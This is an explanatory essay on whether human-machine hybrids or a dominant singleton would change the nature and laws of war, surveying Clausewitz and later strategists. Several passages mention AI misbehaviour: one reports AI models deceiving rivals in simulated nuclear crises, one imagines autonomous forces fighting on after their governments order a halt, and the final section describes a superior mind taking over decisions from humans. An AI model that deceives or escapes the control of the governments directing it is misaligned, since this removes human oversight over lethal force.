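# How human-machine hybrids and a single dominant power would change war and its laws

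## What is meant by the nature of war, a hybrid and a singleton

Military theorists, philosophers and lawyers have begun to ask what would become of war if humans were no longer the only ones fighting it. Two prospects prompt the question. People may come to fight as hybrids, joined so closely to machines that the machines supply part of what they perceive or decide. Or a singleton may emerge, a single agency strong enough to rule everyone, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) discussed in *What is a Singleton?*. The military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2023) brought both ideas into military debate in *The Singleton Paradox* and a companion article. Some writers expect a new kind of war, some expect war to end, and others expect no fundamental change. They often use the same words in different senses, so this section first defines the terms.

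### Clausewitz's account of war

Discussions of the nature of war usually start with *On War*, an unfinished treatise by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz that his widow published in 1832. Clausewitz defined war as the use of force to compel an enemy to do our will. He pictured it as a duel on a larger scale, which requires an opponent who fights back. He observed that a war really begins when the defender decides to resist, because an aggressor who met no resistance would take what he came for without fighting.

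According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Clausewitz's Definition of War and its Limits*, Clausewitz did not count murders, gang fights, riots or massacres as war, and kept the word for a clash of major interests that the parties settle by bloodshed. He was thinking mostly of states with organised armies. He knew about the partisans who fought Napoleon in Spain, but he thought such fighters could help regular armies and did not foresee that they might win a war alone.

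Clausewitz also held that war continues policy with other means. Once fighting starts, a government's political aims still determine how hard it fights and when it stops. He contrasted this with "pure war", a single collision of forces with no politics before or after it, which he regarded as a logical fantasy.

Clausewitz described real wars as a mixture of three tendencies, which he called a trinity. The first is passion, the hatred and enmity that move people to fight. The second is chance, which affects every plan. The third is the subordination of war to policy, which involves judging whether the likely gains justify the fighting. He linked passion mainly with the people, chance with the commander and the army, and policy with the government. The proportions vary: a war of national survival may run on hatred, while a quarrel over a border post may involve very little. Many English readers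 know this as the "paradoxical" trinity, but the military historian Antulio Echevarria (2019) points out in *When the Clausewitzian Trinity is Not Paradoxical* that the adjective comes from the translators Michael Howard and Peter Paret. The original German is closer to "wondrous".

Clausewitz used the word "friction" for whatever separates real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. He gave the example of a traveller who expects an easy last stretch of road in the evening, then finds no fresh horses, bad roads and a dark night. In war, fog keeps a battery from firing at the right moment, or rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. A battalion is made up of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. Danger and exhaustion make these difficulties worse. He compared acting in war to walking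 in water, where the most natural movement becomes clumsy.

*Human Factors In Warfare*, from The Dupuy Institute, recounts how the American soldier and historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure friction, which Clausewitz thought nobody could do. A company of 200 soldiers has about seven times the average exposure to enemy fire of an army group of 100,000, but in intense combat its casualty rate can be up to 70 times higher. Dupuy attributed the remaining factor of ten to friction, which builds up as units grow and keeps weapons from doing the harm they could do in theory. He inferred this from casualty records and saw it as only a beginning.

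### Nature and character

Today's officers and scholars usually treat the clash of wills, the trinity and friction as part of the *nature* of war, meaning what makes something war at all. The *character* of war is how people fight in a given period, including their weapons, organisation and tactics. Mewett (2014), in *Understanding War's Enduring Nature Alongside its Changing Character*, gives the standard doctrine that the tools and methods of war change over time but its nature does not.

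In *War's Logic*, Echevarria describes how two American strategists, the naval writer Alfred Thayer Mahan and the airman Billy Mitchell, both traced war to the competitive side of human nature. They agreed about war's nature but disagreed about its character, because Mahan believed in surface fleets and Mitchell thought aircraft had made them obsolete.

American military writers used war's "nature" and "character" interchangeably until the early 1990s. Then, according to Echevarria's *Dueling Natures* (2008), one school began to argue that information technology would change war's very nature by lifting the "fog of war", the uncertainty about where the enemy is and what he is doing. Air power enthusiasts liked the idea. Advocates of armies and navies replied that no technology could do that, and that a prudent country still needed large reserves. The two sides compromised by separating the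 two terms and agreeing that technology could transform war's character but not its nature.

The claim that war's nature never changes is a modern doctrine, whatever its merits. *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature* (Echevarria, 2017) shows that Clausewitz called war's nature composite and variable in his later revisions, and that in 1812 he and several fellow officers declared that the French Revolution had changed it.

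### Four kinds of hybrid

A hybrid is an actor that fights or commands, and whose perception or decisions come partly from a person and partly from a machine. The word covers very different cases, and only the mildest is common today.

The mildest case of a hybrid is a commander who takes advice from AI. The Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, combines intelligence and other data for American commanders and helps them choose targets faster. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a demonstration in which a US Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. A Pentagon official credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during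 the 2026 campaign against Iran, or roughly one every four minutes. The commander and the software count as a hybrid, even though nobody's body has changed, because the commander sees the battlefield largely as the software presents it.

A soldier with an implant or other bodily enhancement goes a step further. The key device is the brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands for a machine. In 2015 a paralysed woman with a small surgical implant steered a virtual F-35 fighter, and by 2018 a user could command three simulated aircraft at once, according to Defense One's *It's Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm* (2018). Popular Science's *Patient with paralysis uses mind to pilot virtual quadcopter* describes a later experiment in which a volunteer flew a virtual drone through hoops by thinking about moving groups of fingers. Some interfaces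 also send signals to the brain. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2016), reported that Nathan Copeland, a volunteer with quadriplegia, received signals in his brain from a robotic arm.

These were demonstrations with volunteers, several of them paralysed, and the aircraft existed only in simulation. American special operations forces have deployed something much more modest, a wearable system that monitors the body. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Moving at warp speed toward developing the cyborg soldier* treats this system as a step towards closer integration. According to a study for the US Defense Department, enhanced eyesight and hearing, a bodysuit that controls the muscles, and two-way data links to the brain would all be technically feasible by 2050 or earlier.

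Machines can also link people into a group. The same study predicted that soldiers would communicate directly with unmanned systems and with each other through "brain-to-brain interactions", according to The Washington Times (2019). RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game that gave players a set of imaginary brain-computer tools for fighting in cities. Brain-to-brain communication seemed the most transformative, but players warned that the tools' usefulness would depend on how reliably they worked in combat. If brain-to-brain communication ever worked well, it might be hard to tell which squad member had noticed a threat or chosen to fire.

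The most extreme kind of hybrid is a mind so altered, or so completely copied into a computer, that it may no longer count as human. Bostrom describes a "transcending upload", a biological mind that is copied into a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human mind. Zweibelson adds a person whose genetically modified intellect is so advanced that they might belong to a different species. Neither exists, but both matter to the argument because, unlike an officer reading a screen, they raise the question of whether a human is still doing the fighting.

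### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's part in a machine's decisions by their place relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding a target, deciding what to do and acting. A human *in* the loop has to approve each attack. A human *on* the loop supervises a machine that attacks unless the human stops it, as when a sailor watches a warship's defensive gun, in automatic mode, fire at incoming missiles. When the human is *out* of the loop, the machine picks and attacks targets and no one can intervene, as with a drone that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects.

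Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign against Iran, said in a briefing reported in The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* that "humans are always in the loop in this process." The phrase means that a person gives the final approval, but it doesn't specify how long that person had to think or whether he or she could have spotted a mistake in what the software offered. Zweibelson also writes of humans "on top of the loop", who set limits in advance within which an AI may use lethal force. They make their decision before the machine has found any particular target.

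### The singleton

The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Bostrom uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers would include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

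Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine could also be one, if nothing else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. A singleton could even have no ruler. For example, a moral code might require its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough people have joined and can check on one another, holdouts do better by joining too, and the code may spread to everyone. If it then coordinates behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom counts the code and its followers as one agency.

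A singleton therefore need not be an AI, a tyranny or internally uniform. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue conflicting goals and may decide what the state does. A superintelligent singleton might only keep the peace and go almost unnoticed in daily life. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that no participant can safely leave. Zweibelson mostly uses the term to mean an artificial intelligence, so his singleton is narrower than Bostrom's.

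A singleton is a political structure, unlike the technological singularity, which is a hypothetical point at which machines improve technology so fast that humans can no longer follow or predict it. The two are easily confused, but either could occur without the other. States might form a singleton, such as a world republic, by treaty without any leap in technology, and several rival powers might all experience such runaway progress without any of them becoming dominant.

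A leading state is not a singleton either. The United States has the most powerful armed forces in the world, but it cannot stop Russia or China from keeping nuclear weapons that could destroy it. Bostrom elsewhere calls a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage. A state with that advantage could make itself a singleton but might choose not to.

### The laws of war

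Clausewitz thought the laws of war hardly worth mentioning. The main modern treaties, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, came long after him. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, govern conduct in armed conflict and apply to both sides, whoever started the war.

A combatant is a person entitled to fight for a party to an armed conflict between states. The enemy may attack combatants at almost any time, even when they are retreating or asleep. In return, an enemy who captures them must hold them as prisoners of war and may not prosecute them merely for having fought. No one may attack combatants who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

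Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object such as a bridge becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting.

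The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, when the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The test is what a commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not how the attack turned out. The treaties do not specify how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify, so someone has to judge each case.

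The rule of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Defenders must also take precautions, such as keeping military equipment away from crowded areas where they can.

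Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own review and need not publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

Meaningful human control is a newer and less settled idea. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013, and it does not appear in the Geneva Conventions. It means the minimum human oversight that should be required for choosing and attacking targets, but people disagree about what that minimum is. Some would require a person to approve every strike. Others would let a machine attack by itself within limits a person has set on place, time and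 type of target, provided that the person understands how the machine is likely to behave.

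## The case that war keeps its nature whoever fights it

The argument that war's nature stays the same starts from Clausewitz's definition of war as force used to compel an enemy who resists. If he is right, a new weapon changes how force is used but doesn't create the quarrel or remove the opponent. Suppose one government sends robots to take a province and another sends robots to hold it. The two governments still disagree about who should rule there, each still tries to break the other's resistance, and neither knows beforehand who will win. On this view, a commander who picks targets with Maven, or a soldier with a brain implant, has a better means of doing the same thing, as did the first general to use a telegraph.

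Put this way, the argument requires only parties with aims, the use of force and someone who fights back. None of these requires a human body, so the argument covers hybrids and might even cover parties that are not human. Many of its defenders make a narrower claim, that war stays the same because people stay at the centre of it. Giving machines more of the fighting could weaken that claim without affecting the broader one.

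Much of the support for this view comes from history. In *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), a critic of the view who directs the technology centre at the French institute Ifri, summarises the record well. Observers wrongly expected the machine gun to make attack impossible, aircraft to win wars without ground troops, and the atomic bomb to make war obsolete. AI is now everywhere on the Ukrainian front, yet a veteran of the Somme would recognise the trenches, the barbed wire and the artillery duels over a few metres of ground. The Changing Character of War Centre at Oxford, which has studied the question since 2003, also reports a consensus in its research that the essence of war does not change.

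De Roucy-Rochegonde also reports a reply from the American strategist Peter Singer. In Spain in 1936, both sides dug trenches and fought with rifles while the tank, the radio and the aircraft were emerging, which shows that old methods can persist while warfare is changing. AI can also make some of the decisions that most earlier weapons left to people, so the history of gunpowder and tanks is weaker evidence than it looks.

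### Robots and the three tendencies

In *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, written in the winter of 2017–18, Hoffman examined how robots and AI would affect each tendency in Clausewitz's trinity. Hoffman, a former Marine infantry officer at the US National Defense University, counted autonomous weapons as the seventh in a series of upheavals that began with the professional armies of the early modern state and later included nuclear weapons and information technology.

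Hoffman thought passion would weaken at home. If robots do the fighting, the public may lose interest in the war and in the armed services. Governments would then find it easier to start and prolong "cabinet wars", which involve few core national interests. Citizens might even come to see sending people into combat as a sign that policy had failed. But automated messages on social media can inflame a government's own population or the enemy's. Passion therefore remains part of war in Hoffman's account, though governments can manipulate it more easily and fewer families have a personal stake in the fighting.

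Machines would remove some sources of chance in war and add others. They don't get tired or frightened, so the friction that comes from exhausted soldiers should shrink. But machines break down, and a system that learns may learn something its makers never intended. An enemy will look for flaws and plant false data, and a headquarters that trusts a corrupted database may blunder badly. Hoffman expected software to sharpen a commander's *coup d'oeil*, Clausewitz's term for the ability to grasp a situation at a glance, but rarely to replace it. He also cited the historian Williamson Murray, who argues that no amount of computing power will let anyone foresee all the ways an enemy will adapt. Better machines do not obviously weaken Murray's point, because the enemy may have them too.

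Hoffman worried more about political direction. Cyberattacks and very fast missiles leave leaders little time, so they have to authorise responses in advance and delegate them to lower levels or to machines. He asked whether this would take policy out of the conflict and, if so, whether war's nature would have changed. He answered that war will remain an instrument of policy "as long as humans are responsible for directing war", for writing the code, and for fielding and maintaining the machines.

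Hoffman is therefore a less orthodox defender of continuity than his conclusion suggests. He wrote that autonomy will change the nature of war in several ways, but also that politically directed violence, friction and chance will endure. Both statements can be true only if war's nature can change by degrees. Hoffman took that idea from Echevarria, who holds that new weapons can strengthen or weaken the three tendencies of passion, chance and policy but will probably never eliminate any of them. Hoffman gives reasons to agree about passion and chance, but he mostly assumes that the same is true of policy, since his condition already puts people in charge.

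### The human core

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, Alloui-Cros (2022) argued that AI makes the nature of war clearer. Machines can take over practical details, such as tracking the battlefield and identifying possible courses of action, freeing people to concentrate on politics, psychology and ethics, which in his view were always what war was about. He saw nuclear weapons as a precedent, because they raised the stakes so far that human psychology and moral judgment mattered more than before in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

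He based his model of how this might work on chess. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, combined familiar chess ideas in ways nobody had thought of, and strong human players improved by learning from it. A strategist could likewise use AI as a source of options while remaining free to reject them. That freedom is easy to lose in practice. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examined COA-GPT, an experimental planning system, and warned staff officers against relying too heavily on its metrics and outputs.

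Alloui-Cros also argued that there are parts of war no machine can grasp. War begins when somebody refuses to submit, and he thought AI could neither conceive of such dissent nor compute the will to resist. This is hard to accept given his own example of Cicero, an AI from Meta that achieved top results in *Diplomacy*, a board game that depends almost entirely on negotiation and psychology. A program that negotiates well must have some working model of when people will refuse. Alloui-Cros could answer that the program has nothing at stake in the outcome. That may be so, but it concerns who suffers in war and doesn't limit what a machine can do.

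In *Artificial Intelligence Changing the Nature of War*, the Royal Air Force officer Morton went through the trinity much as Hoffman did and concluded that violence, chance and friction will endure. Morton also cited an analysis by Stephen Biddle, which found that the side with better technology won only eight of 16 wars between 1956 and 1992. Morton's other example was 1940, when the Germans had about as many tanks as the British and French but won by combining them with infantry, engineers and aircraft, and by making decisions quickly. These cases suggest that better technology doesn't free an army from friction. They are weak evidence about the nature of war, since a conflict is a war whether or not the better-equipped side wins.

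If human beings give war its nature, as Morton argues, then replacing them with machines on the battlefield would presumably change it. Morton even regards human failings such as fear, indecision and exhaustion as a safety net, because they help keep wars from going to extremes. The case for continuity therefore depends on a forecast that politicians are unlikely to cede control to a machine. That forecast is plausible for the decision to go to war, but much less so for decisions that take seconds, where, as de Roucy-Rochegonde argues, the side that stops to consult a human puts itself at a disadvantage. She notes that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting program, had only a few dozen seconds to approve a target.

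### Why war is hard to automate

Machines may never replace people on a large scale, because war destroys the conditions that machines need. This argument, which the political scientist Jon Lindsay developed in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), indirectly supports the view that war keeps its nature. Lindsay divided decision-making into data, prediction, judgment and action. He wrote that AI automates prediction, which means using the information one has to fill in what is missing. People still have to supply good data and judge which outcomes are worth having. For example, a program can forecast the probability of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

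In commerce, institutions supply both of these things. Companies share technical standards, repeat similar transactions millions of times and usually know what they are trying to achieve. In war the enemy hides and lies, officials on the same side disagree about the aims, and each campaign has features that no earlier one had. Lindsay checked war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had listed for tasks that suit machine learning, including large data sets, clear feedback and a situation that changes slowly. He found that war complicates all eight, and that only tolerance for error looked fairly easy to meet. If AI does make war faster, it will also undermine the stability it needs to work.

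Lindsay used the example of the automated shield against ballistic missiles that the Reagan administration wanted in the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions, or know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like. Programmers normally make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but this war would last 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for such repairs.

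The most bureaucratic parts of war are therefore the easiest to automate. Lindsay expected more from AI in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis than in robot armies. He also expected armies that adopt AI to depend more on people, because somebody has to maintain the data, repair the systems and settle disputes about what the systems are for. Enemies would respond by corrupting the data or moving the fight to places the machines were not trained for.

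Events since then have given this argument mixed support. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had, for the first time in history, taken an enemy position using only robots and drones. War has also proved to generate a lot of data. De Roucy-Rochegonde describes technology companies that came to Ukraine partly for operational data, and developers who revise their software almost in real time as reports arrive from the front. A long war along a fairly static front provides some of the repetition that Lindsay thought war lacked, though systems trained there may still fail in a different war.

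Lindsay had another argument that doesn't depend on machines being bad at fighting. War can settle a dispute partly because each side learns how much the other is willing to suffer. A state that fights with robots can kill without losing its own soldiers, so its enemy learns nothing about its resolve and may test it by attacking civilians or dragging out the war. Lindsay saw some evidence of this in American drone campaigns. If he is right, people would still die in wars even if excellent robots did the fighting.

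### Doubts inside the profession

In February 2018 a reporter asked Jim Mattis, a retired Marine general who was then US Defense Secretary, whether AI was making war less human. According to the US Department of Defense's official transcript, *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C*, he began with the standard doctrine that war's nature doesn't change. He said this nature was "almost like H2O", a mixture of things such as technology, courage and fear, and that even a drone is not really unmanned, because so many people are involved in flying it. But he called AI "fundamentally different" and said he was "certainly questioning my original premise that the fundamental nature of war will not change", though he didn't have the answers yet. AFP's *Artificial intelligence poses questions for nature of war* (2018) presented this as a general doubting his own theories, since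 he had distinguished war's unchanging nature from its changing character in his own writings.

He also supposed that a human would always do something at some point, even if only to "open the garage door and let them out." If that is enough human involvement, almost any machine war would count as war in the old sense. But he named a way the doctrine could fail when he said that fighting would no longer serve a political purpose if it ever ran completely on automatic pilot, with everyone a spectator.

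Mattis was not the only doubter. Hoffman quotes Robert Work, a deputy defense secretary who had championed military AI, as saying in 2017 that he was starting to believe "very, very deeply" that AI would change the nature of war. An article from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) called the doctrine one of today's "most sacred mantras" and said that from one perspective it was "dangerously wrong". These doubts show that people who knew the doctrine well did not find it self-evident, but they are not evidence about war itself. The argument continues, sometimes in a narrower form. Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* (2026) asks whether robots will change war's "grammar", Clausewitz's word for the rules of fighting as opposed to its political logic.

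### A finding or a definition?

The British-American strategist Colin Gray was among the firmest defenders of the view that war's nature does not change. In *How Has War Changed Since the End of the Cold War?*, Gray (2005) wrote that if war's nature were to alter, "it would become something else," which he called a "logical and empirical point". The logic is sound but empty, because by definition anything that loses its nature becomes something else. No observation could refute the statement, and we can't use it to decide whether future fighting between machines will be war.

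Gray also made empirical arguments. When other scholars claimed that the ethnic and religious conflicts of the 1990s were "new wars" beyond Clausewitz's theory, he replied that communities had always fought each other, and that such fighting was to be expected when empires broke up. Evidence could count against that historical claim. But he also said that a post-Clausewitzian war was impossible, which again depends on how war is defined.

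Echevarria objected to the doctrine on different grounds. He argued in 2008 that if war's nature never varied, every war would follow the same pattern, and if one war escalated they all would. Hardly anyone believes that. He suggested that defenders of the doctrine mean that every war contains hostility, chance and purpose, in proportions that vary widely. He admitted that this leaves war with "an unchanging nature that is itself changeable". It is a better claim than Gray's because it could turn out to be false, if some future conflict lacked one of the three.

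Passion is unlikely to settle whether war's nature would change. In *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, a direct reply to Alloui-Cros, Compagnoni (2023) points out that Clausewitz distinguished hostile feelings from hostile intentions, and that the intentions can exist without the feelings. A war without hatred would therefore be unusual, but it would do little to refute Clausewitz's account. The possible loss of chance is a slightly stronger reason to think war's nature would change. Compagnoni imagines two superintelligent commanders who calculate how a battle would end, agree on the answer and destroy their own forces accordingly. But this requires almost perfect knowledge, and he accepts that perfect knowledge is impossible.

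The clearest test concerns the claim that organised violence between armed forces always continues somebody's policy. It would count against this claim if the autonomous forces of two states kept attacking each other for months, adapting to each other's tactics, after both governments had ordered them to stop. The fighting would be organised and violent, and each force would meet real opposition, but it would no longer serve anyone's policy. A short malfunction would not be enough, since friction already covers weapons that go astray.

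A defender could reply that such fighting was not war. Compagnoni says something similar about an AI that turns violent without a freely chosen purpose, calling this "an unnatural disaster". A defender can define war this way, but if they do so whenever a counterexample turns up, they are no longer making a prediction about future conflict.

Nothing like this test case has happened yet. The robots that took the Russian position in April 2026 were used to pursue the Ukrainian government's aims. De Roucy-Rochegonde also cites a Ukrainian drone maker who revealed in June 2026 that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, in a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. But people had set up that test, and it was part of a war with a political purpose. Both cases are consistent with the doctrine, but neither is a difficult test of it.

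The historian Jeremy Black offers a stricter version, which Gray quotes with approval. For Black, the constant in war is the willingness of organised groups to kill "and, in particular, to risk death". By that standard, a war fought only by robots, with no danger to anyone on either side, would change war's nature. Such a war may not stay bloodless, though, given Lindsay's argument about resolve.

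### Which premises still matter

Several of these writers were describing a technology that has since changed. Hoffman thought deep-learning AI was at least a decade away, although the Go program he discussed was already an example of it. Alloui-Cros had in mind systems that excel at one task. He thought enemies would find them easy to predict, and that making them more flexible would make them less accurate. Lindsay treated all the AI then attracting attention as automated prediction, called artificial general intelligence "still just science fiction", and joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away. General-purpose models have since improved at many tasks at once and can carry out long pieces of work by themselves.

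The basic argument for continuity doesn't depend on those premises, because a machine that serves a government's aims is an instrument of policy however intelligent it is. The premises gave a reason to expect that people would stay in charge, which was that machines couldn't do the job. Without that reason, human control depends on whether governments want to keep it and whether they can, and the speed of combat gives them a motive to give some of it up.

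The two versions of the continuity view also disagree about machines with aims of their own. If such a machine fought an opponent who resisted, the broad version could still call that a war. Compagnoni allows that artificial minds might form societies and fight wars among themselves, though he thinks those wars would have a nature of their own. On the narrow version, which Morton and Alloui-Cros hold, war would have changed or ended. De Roucy-Rochegonde accepts the narrow version's starting point, that war is an act of human will, but reaches the opposite conclusion, that if AI changes how people judge and act, it changes the nature of war, even while people still do the fighting.

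## The case that hybrids of humans and machines would wage a different kind of war

De Roucy-Rochegonde infers that a change in how people judge and act changes the nature of war. This inference needs more support, since armies have changed how they make decisions many times. Three writers try to provide it. Peter Layton, a fellow of the British defence institute RUSI, thinks that a commander and a machine thinking together form a new kind of actor. Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, thinks that strategy rests on an evolved human psychology that machines lack. Zweibelson thinks that people will gradually lose their role in decisions until a superior mind makes all of them.

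These arguments concern different kinds of hybrid. Layton's applies to any officer who uses targeting software today. Payne's grows stronger as the human contributes less, and Zweibelson's ends with minds that do not exist yet.

### Thinking together

Layton's 2025 RUSI commentary, *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, starts from Clausewitz's trinity, whose elements he calls "profoundly and exclusively human". Machine learning optimises whatever task it is given and has no passion, creativity or politics. When a commander works with such a system, decisions come from both, through what Layton calls shared cognition. He concludes that these teams are "truly new actors" that bring "a step change in the nature of war".

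The weak point in the argument is the step from a new actor in war to a new nature of war. Layton describes the team's agency as the sum of human and artificial intelligence, but adding a machine to a commander does not remove the commander's passion or political purpose. Layton's reply is that the balance within a team can shift towards the machine. In Gaza, Israeli officers came to trust the targeting program Lavender so much that they treated its proposals like a human colleague's. Hamas's foot soldiers were easier to find than its senior commanders, so foot soldiers filled the target lists, although the commanders mattered more. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. Layton suggests that the software helped push the army into a war of attrition, which was still going on more than 14 months later.

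Layton thinks that human-machine teams will drift towards positional warfare without noticing. Positional warfare makes the enemy attack on unfavourable ground and destroys his troops and equipment faster than he can replace them, and machines can model those losses and replacements. Manoeuvre warfare aims to surprise enemy commanders so badly that their will to resist collapses, and planning it requires a judgment about their psychology. Two armies with such teams might fight each other to a standstill. Layton's possible example is Ukraine in 2023, when the front became more static while Ukrainian forces were making wider use of Delta, a system that combines battlefield information from many sources. He calls the connection "conceivable, but unprovable".

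The static front has simpler explanations, such as the deep minefields and trenches that Russia prepared before Ukraine's offensive that year. Armies can also favour what they can count without the help of machines. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Layton may be right about positional warfare, but he treats it as a change in war's character, not its nature. The software's bias would change war's nature only if it replaced the political aim. In Gaza, the Israeli government still wanted to destroy Hamas, and Layton's complaint is that the method may have served that aim badly.

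Shared cognition also may not be new. A nineteenth-century general staff combined the work of many officers with maps and railway timetables to produce plans that no single member could have made. Layton would presumably answer that all the minds in a general staff were human. He doesn't explain at length why that should matter so much, but Payne does.

### Strategy and the evolved mind

Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that every earlier military technology left the psychological essence of conflict intact, meaning that "evolved, embodied and encultured human minds" still made strategy. He suggested there have been only two real revolutions. The first was the leap in human cognition about 100,000 years ago that brought language, empathy and toolmaking. The second is happening now, as strategy moves beyond biological intelligence.

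Payne gave the evolutionary background in *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, published the same year. According to a review from Air University Press, he argued that groups prevail by gathering larger numbers or by deceiving their rivals. Both require a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Writing came close to changing the basis of strategy, because it let people record their strategic thinking and examine it later. But it did not alter their evolved psychology, according to another Air University Press review.

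Payne's main comparison is with nuclear weapons. He disagrees with the strategist Bernard Brodie, who reportedly said on hearing of the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete. The bomb made mistakes far more dangerous, but human minds were still making them. Although some theorists used game theory to make nuclear strategy purely rational, leaders in real crises behaved much as leaders always had. Khrushchev misjudged how the Americans would react to his missiles in Cuba, and in 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer caused alarm in Moscow.

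Payne's clearest example of what machines might change is loss aversion. People value what they already have more than what they might gain, and they take bigger gambles when they are losing. Payne thinks this partly explains why Clausewitz considered defence stronger than attack. Suppose two states want a valley that is worth the same to each. The state that holds it will usually fight harder, because giving it up would feel like a loss. A machine without that feeling would fight as hard to take the valley as to keep it, and in either case would stop once its losses exceeded the valley's value. Payne expected AI to favour the attacker, partly for this reason and partly because of the machines' speed.

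If he is right, wars would start more easily and end at different points. But the two states would still use force to decide who gets the valley, so this looks like a change in how war is waged. Payne partly agrees with Hoffman about what will endure. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said that violence between groups of people, emotion and chance would last for a long time, while decision-making would change. Payne counts decision-making as part of war's nature and Hoffman generally does not, so much of their disagreement is about what the word "nature" covers.

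Part of the case is about more than wording, though. Force can bend an enemy's will through fear, grief and exhaustion as well as through physical destruction. If a machine decided when its side should surrender, the enemy could not frighten it or wear it down, and would have to change the machine's calculations or destroy what it controlled. This comes closer to changing war's nature than loss aversion does, because it affects how force compels anyone. It would happen only if people let a machine make the final decision to surrender, and Payne expected people to keep a role in strategic decisions for the rest of his lifetime.

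Payne's argument also applies less to hybrids than to machines acting alone, because the person in a hybrid still has an evolved human psychology. The engineer Kevin Warwick writes in an endorsement on Georgetown University Press' page for *Strategy Evolution and War* that hybrids would have at least "some sort of psychological basis" for their planning. Payne compares a strategist working with AI to a chess player who tries out moves on a computer, or a choreographer who takes suggestions for steps from an algorithm, and in both cases a human still decides which ones to use.

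Hybrids could still change how wars begin, because neither side may know how much freedom the other has given its machines. Payne described a RAND tabletop game about a crisis in East Asia, in which human players imagined that the United States and China each had a different mix of people and strategic machines. As he remembered it, both sides escalated quickly because each assumed that the other had left more of the decision to its machines, and so wanted to move first. No computer took part, so the players were reacting to their own beliefs about a hybrid opponent. One game is weak evidence, but this kind of escalation doesn't require machines that think in strange ways.

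The evolutionary part of the argument is less secure. A review from NDU Press (2019) notes that Payne admits his argument is speculative and draws his evolutionary psychology from other authors. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) repeats that machines lack the bodily and emotional basis of human strategy, but also reports that in simulated nuclear crises, leading AI models tried to deceive their rivals and reasoned about what those rivals believed. If deception and theory of mind no longer separate people from machines, the remaining differences are mostly fear, loss and having a body that can die.

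### From in the loop to under it

*Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) focuses more on who is left making decisions than on how machines think. Its title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound like slow whale sounds to a computer.

Zweibelson expects people to move gradually from in the loop, where most are now, to on the loop, where they supervise the machines. Very fast missiles and drone swarms may then leave no time even for that. People would be out of the loop or, in his preferred term, *behind* it, preparing the system beforehand and dealing with the results afterwards. Competition drives each step, since stopping to consult a person takes time.

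At the last stage people are *under* the loop. A single superior mind carries out the whole cycle and, in Zweibelson's terms, becomes the loop. Ordinary people would become its wards. This mind could be an AI, such as the singleton, or an enhanced human. Zweibelson takes several routes to enhancement from Bostrom, including embryo selection over many generations, brain implants, and networks that join people into a collective intelligence.

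Zweibelson argues that human-machine hybrids could change war itself because war is a human invention. Animals fight, but they have no strategy, law or politics, and he thinks new kinds of minds might turn war into something we could not recognise. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from war being a human invention. People also invented chess, and its rules stayed the same when computers became far better at it than any human.

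Being behind the loop also has a precedent. Before the telegraph, a government that sent a fleet across the ocean gave its admiral instructions and might wait months to learn what he had done. Those were still wars in the ordinary sense, because the admiral was pursuing his government's aims. A machine can also pursue a government's aims, although it may be harder to predict than an admiral. Being under the loop is different because no human government sets the aims.

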